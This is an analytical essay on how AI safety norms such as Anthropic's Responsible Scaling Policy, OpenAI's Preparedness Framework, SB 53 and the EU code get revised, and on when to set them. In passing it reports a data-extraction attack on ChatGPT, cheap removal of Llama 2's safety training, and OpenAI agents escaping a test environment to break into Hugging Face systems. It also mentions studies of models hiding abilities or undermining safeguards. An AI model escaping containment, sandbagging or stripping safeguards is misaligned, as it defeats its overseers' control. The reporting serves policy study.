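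Communities can also make change easier in one direction than the other. Permissive licences are easier to tighten than copyleft ones are to relax, and when NIH shifted the burden of proof in 1978, the change favoured relaxation wherever evidence was limited. The default outcome also matters. If Congress fails to renew its budget clause, the FDA can again consider applications to create gene-edited babies, whereas the 14-day limit stays unless Parliament acts.

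## How AI safety norms have been revised so far

AI developers can revise most of their own safety norms easily. A company's executives and board can rewrite its safety policy on their own, and Anthropic has revised its main safety policy eight times in under three years. Publishing a model's weights is the exception, because nobody can undo it.

### Principles and publication rules

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a meeting on AI at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Blue and Hogan (2024) report in *Getting democracy wrong* that the meeting produced 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, which favoured wording that few could object to. One principle asks developers to cooperate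 so that they don't cut corners on safety, but a developer who ignores it faces no penalty.

The Asilomar AI Principles haven't changed since 2017. This isn't lock-in, because people can ignore the principles without penalty and so have no need to revise them. Blue and Hogan object that many of the principles are vague and that an invitation-only meeting gave industry too much control over the debate. They also point out that the recombinant DNA researchers paused their experiments before meeting to write rules, whereas the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models only in March 2023, six years after its meeting. By then companies had products and paying customers, and none of the leading developers announced a pause.

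In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for misuse between releases. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

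Delaying GPT-2's full release made sense only if others couldn't soon build the same thing. In August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI later tightened its publication norms, partly for commercial reasons. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let people use the model only through its servers. In 2023 it also withheld GPT-4's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

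Big conferences can enforce norms among academic AI researchers, whose careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. A year later they replaced the statement with a lighter but broader checklist, which asks authors whether they have discussed harms and also covers matters such as reproducibility. Authors can answer "no" without automatic rejection.

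The ICML conference began requiring impact statements in 2024 but offered a ready-made sentence for authors who saw nothing worth highlighting. Early security sections in IETF documents were often just as perfunctory, but conference organisers could ask for more in their next call for papers.

### Releasing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and retrain the model. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in a version of Llama 2 for under $200.

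Suppose a model is worth 10 a year to the world if its weights are public and 6 if people can use it only through the developer's servers. There is also a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing the weights causes harm of 300. Releasing them at once has an expected value of 2 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 5 over two years. Hosting the model for a year, then releasing the weights if it has proved safe and continuing to host it if not, has an expected value of 6 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 15.8.

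But if another developer is about to release an equally dangerous model, the expected harm of 15 occurs either way. Waiting then gives only 0.8, so releasing at once is better. The case for holding back therefore depends heavily on what competitors do, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

Developers have moved toward both openness and caution in releasing model weights. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights within about a week, and Meta released Llama 2 openly that July. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models for further safety tests, and Sam Altman pointed out that nobody can pull weights back once they are released. Before the models came out in August, OpenAI researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve.

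In late 2026, open release is still common, but the leading US companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind those private models. A US company that holds back its weights can therefore delay the open release of a given capability, but probably not for long.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

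Company safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it needs before it proceeds. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, under which Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

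Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes it possible to follow each revision:

| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and required reports on abilities and safeguards | Full evaluations every six months instead of three, and fewer specified tests |
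| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Stopped requiring one security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public Risk Reports and safety goals, with outside review in some cases | Made promises to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | – |
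| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Only 200 or more employees, not all staff with regular clearance, must see reports in full |

Versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Anthropic's policy mostly revised definitions. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on changes since the previous report.

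In version 3.4, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. Anthropic does not promise a delay when a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind, though it would "strongly consider" one. That case is probably the most likely, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

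A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 adds that the overall pace has to rise. Suppose other obstacles would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the model still wouldn't qualify because the overall pace would be no faster than before.

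Anthropic's argument for the rewrite is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Suppose a careful company adds 1 point of risk and two rivals add 2 points each, but the careful company's published research cuts each rival's risk by half a point. The total risk is then 4 points whether it continues (1 + 1.5 + 1.5) or stops (2 + 2). If its research cuts each rival's risk by only a quarter of a point, the total is 4.5 if it continues, so it should stop. The argument is valid, but it depends on how much the company reduces the risk from other developers, which it has an interest in overestimating.

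People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the employee who led the rewrite, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that its commitments were binding. A commenter replies that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy that way, and that going from an unconditional promise to a conditional one is a massive change. Version 2.0 partly supports both views. A footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, but the summary at the front, which is what most people read, didn't mention it.

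Anthropic faced few procedural obstacles to revising its policy, but the revision damaged trust in the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

Anthropic's practice later became stricter than its written policy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release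 of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can drop them even more easily than it changed the policy.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

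The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has just two levels, high and critical. OpenAI may release a high-risk model if it has sufficient safeguards, but must halt development of a critical one until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and dropped a rule to repeat its tests each time effective computing power doubled. It also made the framework stricter by giving AI self-improvement its own category and beginning to study whether models might hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

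OpenAI also added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that adjusting the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. As at Anthropic, a few people can revise the framework. OpenAI's leadership decides with advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them.

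### Drift or learning?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk that AI companies are gradually getting used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, but each flight that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable. Eventually, without anyone breaking the rules or knowingly gambling with lives, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

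Barkett and colleagues identify four causes, and find all of them at AI companies:

- production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle;
- false assurance, because each release without a disaster seems to show that the next will be safe;
- structural secrecy, in which warnings don't reach the people who decide;
- weak independent oversight, since companies write, apply and enforce their own policies.

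Companies can reply that they revise their policies because they learn. In its record of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had made the evaluations better, and extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also says that two years had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. But Vaughan's theory also predicts that a company will relax a deadline after missing it and seeing no harm.

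Barkett and colleagues concede that the revisions fit both explanations, learning and drift, and suggest a test. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, rules should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more entrenched.

By that test the record is mixed. Anthropic moved its provisions about competitors from a footnote in its policy to an appendix that governs its promises to delay. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the 2026 change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But the company made that change openly and gave its reasons, whereas Vaughan described people who didn't notice how far they had moved. The stricter steps of late 2026 came after safety incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from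 a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Timing alone can't show whether competition influenced these revisions, because competitive events are so frequent. If rivals released important models at random, once every two weeks on average, about 88% of revisions would come within 30 days after a release even if competition had no influence.

It would help more to know whether a company relaxed a rule just before the rule would have constrained it. Version 2.2 looks suspicious because it took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard it relaxed, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it made the change because few employees could steal a model and the main danger came from users who got round its safeguards. Internal records could show whether staff had reached that view before they knew they would miss the standard. Companies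 could also write down in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a rule and what would make them restore it. If they then tightened rules as readily as they loosened them, learning would better explain the changes.

### Outside evaluators

Someone outside the company would need access to such records. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data,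 legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

On 12 September, Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI. The agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.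 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already called for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme, and thinks it may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The norm will also lapse unless OpenAI and the assessors extend these pilots.

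Amodei says competition for employees leads companies to copy one another's safety practices. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, the first company to adopt a practice would have an advantage in hiring, but competitors would also benefit from adopting the practice's name with weaker terms, because applicants seldom read access agreements.

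### Reporting flaws in AI models

Most people who find a flaw in an AI model don't work for an evaluator. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing, as is customary for software flaws.

The custom fits AI models imperfectly. A developer may not be able to remove a flaw completely, and a trick that exploits it often works on other companies' models too. Terms of use may also forbid the testing that reveals the flaw, so whoever finds it risks losing their account. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form, company programmes that protect people who test in good faith, and a centre that passes reports to every affected developer. Any company can protect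 these testers by changing its own terms, but a shared centre needs many companies to cooperate.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal of building an internal method that finds as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all its bounty participants combined. If this works elsewhere, developers will depend less on outsiders to find known types of flaw. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and outsiders are still useful for noticing problems that a company hasn't thought to test for.

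### When a voluntary practice becomes law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review it every year and publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false statements about how they are following the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

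SB 53 attached penalties to these frameworks but left most of their content to the companies. A company can still lower its standards if it explains why. It also has a new reason to keep its commitments vague, because if it promises tests every three months and finishes three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, it may now break the law. A promise of "regular" tests carries much less legal risk. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can go further than the legal framework, and the company can revise the policy without necessarily changing those documents.

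The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework within five business days of adopting or updating it, and may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself, but the Commission can challenge its judgement and, since August 2026, impose fines.

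Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the European code, which still includes a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic has removed a similar promise from its own policy, but it can't amend the code by itself. If it withdrew from the code, it would have to show the Commission some other way of meeting the same legal duties.

The AI Act also lets the Commission order a company to withdraw or recall a model. That could work for a model on the company's own servers, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

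## Whether to set AI safety norms early or late

Nobody can take back a model's weights, so a rule about releasing them has to come before the release, when people know least about what others will do with the model.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): people can easily change a young technology but don't yet know what to change, and by the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and made it hard to change. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commission could address the dust because it was already visible, but nobody could then have predicted the car's more serious effects with enough certainty to act on them.

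Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, because he didn't expect forecasts to become good enough to rely on. If a decision of this kind turned out to be a mistake, people would soon discover it and could easily undo it. An amendment procedure makes mistakes easier to undo and a duty to report accidents makes them easier to discover, so both follow his advice, but the advice doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

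### Do windows close?

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate the most capable AI models and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for acting early, based partly on the history of the internet. The internet's designers chose conventions that suited a small, trusted community, and those conventions stayed when strangers arrived. By the report's account, their flaws were locked in by 2002 and it was too late to secure the foundations. The chance to govern AI may pass in the same way.

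Bommasani and colleagues show that people had warnings, but they name no secure design that the internet's designers could have adopted, and for mail and naming there probably wasn't one. They cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. But Cerf and Kahn published their protocol only in 1974, so those crimes can't have exploited the internet's design, and the article blamed operating systems. The Morris worm of 1988 used faulty programs and weak passwords. The 2002 study described how many more groups had a stake in the internet by then, which helps explain why change was hard but not what the designers should have done.

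It was still possible to add some security later. Most web traffic is now encrypted, and more than half of routes have signatures. But early neglect delayed these protections by decades and made them expensive to retrofit. The report estimates that poor security costs consumers 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year, but it doesn't separate out the losses that safer protocols would have prevented.

Two of its other cases, seat belts and tobacco, are more useful. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and the US required belts in new cars from 1968, so a late rule can work, at least where people regularly replace the product. AI companies replace their models much faster than drivers replace cars, which should make late rules easier to apply to models that stay on a company's servers. The tobacco case favours early rules on disclosing information. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking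 was harmful while they publicly stressed doubt. A duty to disclose that research would have been a good rule in 1954 whatever the research had found.

Baronchelli adds that AI changes faster than norms form, which is a difficulty for both sides. Universities and journals had to respond to ChatGPT at once, so they wrote rules for the tool as it was then. Institutions also tend to copy whichever one moved first or has the most prestige, so a hasty rule can spread before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. If a norm takes five years to settle and important new models appear every few months, a norm started today will end up governing models nobody has seen, and so will one started in 2030. Waiting helps most when a technology settles down, and AI shows little sign of doing so.

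### The case for waiting

Early rules often specify the wrong things in detail. Baronchelli gives the example of Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. This made some sense for heavy steam engines on roads full of horses, but Parliament didn't repeal the act until 1896, a decade after the first motor cars appeared.

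A modern equivalent may be the use of computing power to decide which AI models need closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If developers get three times as much out of each operation every year, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need only a ninth as many in two years and will fall below the threshold. The act partly allows for this by letting the Commission consider other criteria, such as the number of business users, and letting a scientific panel alert it to models that the threshold misses.

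Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. An audit that costs $5 million takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in revenue, but half at a company with $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but Bommasani and colleagues warn against defining them by measures such as number of employees, because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Large companies also have a strong interest in how the rules are written. Baronchelli recalls that in May 2023 OpenAI called for public oversight of the most powerful systems, then threatened two days later to leave Europe if the EU regulated too much.

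A third danger is false confidence. According to Grace, the weakened strains of *E. coli* that biologists developed after Asilomar were less crippled than people believed. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of an accident in each experiment, but scientists trust it so much that they run three times as many experiments. They can then expect 50% more accidents (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

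Vermeer compared four technologies that people have proposed as models for governing AI. He rated genetic engineering as it was around the time of Asilomar.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
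| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI doesn't fit any of the columns. Training the strongest models takes scarce chips and a lot of money, which resembles nuclear technology, but the result is a file that anyone can copy, which resembles encryption. The internet is a poor match on the first row because its designers saw no overt threat to human safety, whereas people have discussed the dangers of AI from the beginning. This difference makes the internet weaker evidence about AI, but it also gives AI developers less excuse for waiting to set safety norms.

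Vermeer treats encryption as a cautionary tale. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to stop academic research on the subject, which caused a public row. In 1979 it began talks that led to an agreement on a limited security review, but the agreement broke down as commercial uses grew and companies felt excluded from decisions. Export controls then led engineers to include deliberately weak "export-grade" options in their standards. These options outlived the controls, so the government's early action for the sake of security left a lasting weakness. In 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities connected with the options in a radio standard that emergency services use.

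Vermeer also doubted in 2024 that a pause in AI development could work without agreement on the risks. Many people who signed the 2023 call for a pause had ignored it. He thought a serious incident might change this. AI agents have since broken into another company's systems, and the heads of leading AI companies now propose limits.

Grace studied Asilomar in 2015 to see whether it resembled efforts to make AI safe. The biggest difference was timing. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and Baltimore recalled spending little time on dangers more than five years away. People working on AI safety in 2015 were mostly preparing for dangers at least 15 years away. Asilomar is therefore an example of quick action against a near risk rather than early action against a distant one.

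That difference has shrunk as AI has advanced, but other differences matter more now. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that a voluntary agreement like the one biologists reached at Asilomar in 1975 would be harder to reach today, because the field was small then and commercial pressure is now greater. The biologists also expected to relax their rules as they learned more. AI developers keep adding new abilities to their systems, so their rules may need to become stricter, and people rarely campaign for stricter rules on themselves.

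Asilomar can't show whether early safeguards work, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. But it does offer evidence about who should judge the risk. Several of the biologists noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had objected to Berg's experiment, said he would probably have explained the worry away if it had affected his own work.

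### A simple model of timing

Suppose that a community can adopt a rule now or wait until it knows more. The early rule is right with probability *q* and then costs nothing. If it is wrong, living under it and revising it cost *K*. Waiting costs *L*, which combines the harm that occurs in the meantime with the retrofit cost. Acting early is better on average when

(1 − *q*)*K* < *L*.

Suppose *q* = 0.4 and *L* = 5. If *K* is 10, the early rule has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than *L*, so the community should wait. If *K* is 3, the expected loss is only 1.8, so the community should act early. The founders know equally little in both cases. At *K* = 10, they could justify acting early by raising *q* above 0.5, but it may be easier to bring *K* below 8.3 by scheduling a review.

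The formula favors acting early too strongly, because a wrong rule may not prevent the harm that waiting would have allowed. When *K* is less than *L*, the formula implies that acting early is better even if the rule is certain to be wrong. But if *L* is 5 and the harm that a wrong rule fails to prevent makes up 3 of that, the loss from a wrong rule is *K* + 3. At *K* = 3, the community should act early only if (1 − *q*) × 6 < 5, so *q* must be above one sixth.

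The model's worst omission is irreversible harm. Suppose waiting brings a 2% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, which is an expected loss of 20. If an early rule would prevent just a tenth of that expected loss, *L* rises from 5 to 7, and acting early is better even at *K* = 10.

But some rules only postpone a disaster. Grace imagines a dangerous organism that escapes from laboratories about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but if one outbreak would devastate civilization, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

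The model also treats every revision as a correction, but companies can use an easy revision procedure to weaken good rules too. Suppose that *K* = 3 and that companies have a 50% chance of weakening a rule that was right, at a cost of 20. This adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 4 to the early rule's expected cost of 1.8. The total, 5.8, exceeds the cost of waiting, unless companies could weaken a later rule just as easily.

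Companies and the public may disagree about timing even if they agree on every number, because companies would bear much of *K* and the public would bear much of *L*.

### What to fix early and what to leave adjustable

A community can decide the timing of each norm separately. It makes sense to fix a norm early if it would be useful in many different futures and hard to add later. Norms that rest on guesses about current models should stay adjustable, which means setting a first value now and expecting to change it.

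| Norm | When to settle it | Reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Early | Nobody can recover incidents that went unrecorded | Companies may report too little |
| Access for evaluators | Early | Outsiders need records from before a dispute | Evaluators may come to depend on the company |
| Amendment procedure | Early | People agree more easily before they know whom a change will hurt | Companies can use it to weaken rules |
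| Scope | Early | People under a norm seldom ask to widen it | Founders can't foresee every danger |
| Thresholds | Adjustable | The measures behind them go out of date | Companies will lobby over each change |
| Tests | Adjustable | New models outgrow them | Results from different years stop being comparable |
| Deadlines | Adjustable | The speed of attacks and repairs changes | A deadline that bends puts little pressure on anyone |

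Bommasani and colleagues' recommendations on incident reporting fit this approach better than their history of the internet does. They suggest requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Reports would at first cover a narrowly defined set of harms, because a vague duty would make the important cases hard to find, and officials would regularly review whether to add more. Mandatory reporting alone may not be enough, since some evidence suggests that compliance is low even with rules for reporting vaccine reactions. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the regulator, which may make people more willing to admit mistakes.

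Lawmakers can reduce the apparent conflict between fixing a wide scope early and starting with a narrow list of incidents by separating the power to require reports from the initial reporting duties. A law could cover any serious harm from AI but at first require reports only of deaths, large financial losses and security breaches. Officials could then add categories without new legislation. Companies could fairly object that they can't tell what such a law will eventually require, so the law should also require notice and public comment before each addition.

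Giving evaluators access matters partly because later rules will depend on what they find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Ten years of these records would be valuable even if nobody yet knows what level should cause alarm, and nobody could reliably reconstruct them later.

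One objection to adjustable tests is that people need to agree early on what they are measuring. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) examines attempts to make rules and technology compatible in four fields, including nanotechnology and the web. Its lessons include both adaptive governance and early standards for definitions and measurement. A community can do both if it agrees early on how to describe and record a test but leaves the questions and the pass mark open to change. Developers could also run the old test alongside its replacement for a year so that people can compare the results.

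The objection about deadlines is partly right. Project Zero's deadline worked because vendors couldn't negotiate over individual flaws, but Project Zero still shortened it for everyone when conditions changed. A deadline should therefore apply equally to all cases at any given time, but be open to revision over the years.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable, according to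 *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

This proposal rightly fixes a principle early and leaves the numbers adjustable. But a limit that can be loosened also needs a clear condition for tightening it, such as a serious incident or a failed safeguard. Measuring AI against human ability may also cause trouble, because if that ability includes what people can do with AI tools, every better model raises the limit on the next one. Of the six conditions that help a norm change, the proposal most clearly lacks a benefit for whoever moves first, since a company that stops at a limit alone falls behind competitors that don't.

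Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity to set limits on AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Each company would promise not to go below a given perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

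Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. Much of the progress in AI comes from using computing power more efficiently, so a limit on computing power would miss that progress.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. It doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks the measure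 is easy to game. For example, a developer might make a model look weaker by training it without the kind of text used in the test.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest three questions to ask of any threshold: when people can know the figure, how easily they can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Loss does well on the first, since a company knows it before the second stage of training and long before release. It does worse on the third, because outsiders need access to the model to check it, and the company normally keeps the model private.

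Kaplan's objections are a good reason to combine loss with other measures, as Pachocki also proposed, but not to delay the promise itself, because Kaplan agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. The companies could commit now to stopping at agreed limits, give evaluators the access they need to check, and revise the measures every six months. If the companies wait for a perfect measure, they may pass the levels at which a limit would have mattered.

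Britain's proposal is broader. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks are among the norms worth fixing early, and neither depends on a particular measure of AI's abilities. Numerical limits would fit the compact badly, because members would have to renegotiate whenever a number went out of date. They could instead agree on who sets the numbers and how often that body must review them.

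Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. That order makes sense for limits on AI's abilities, since a country that acts alone may only move development elsewhere. It makes less sense for incident reporting, which Britain could require on its own from companies that sell AI there.
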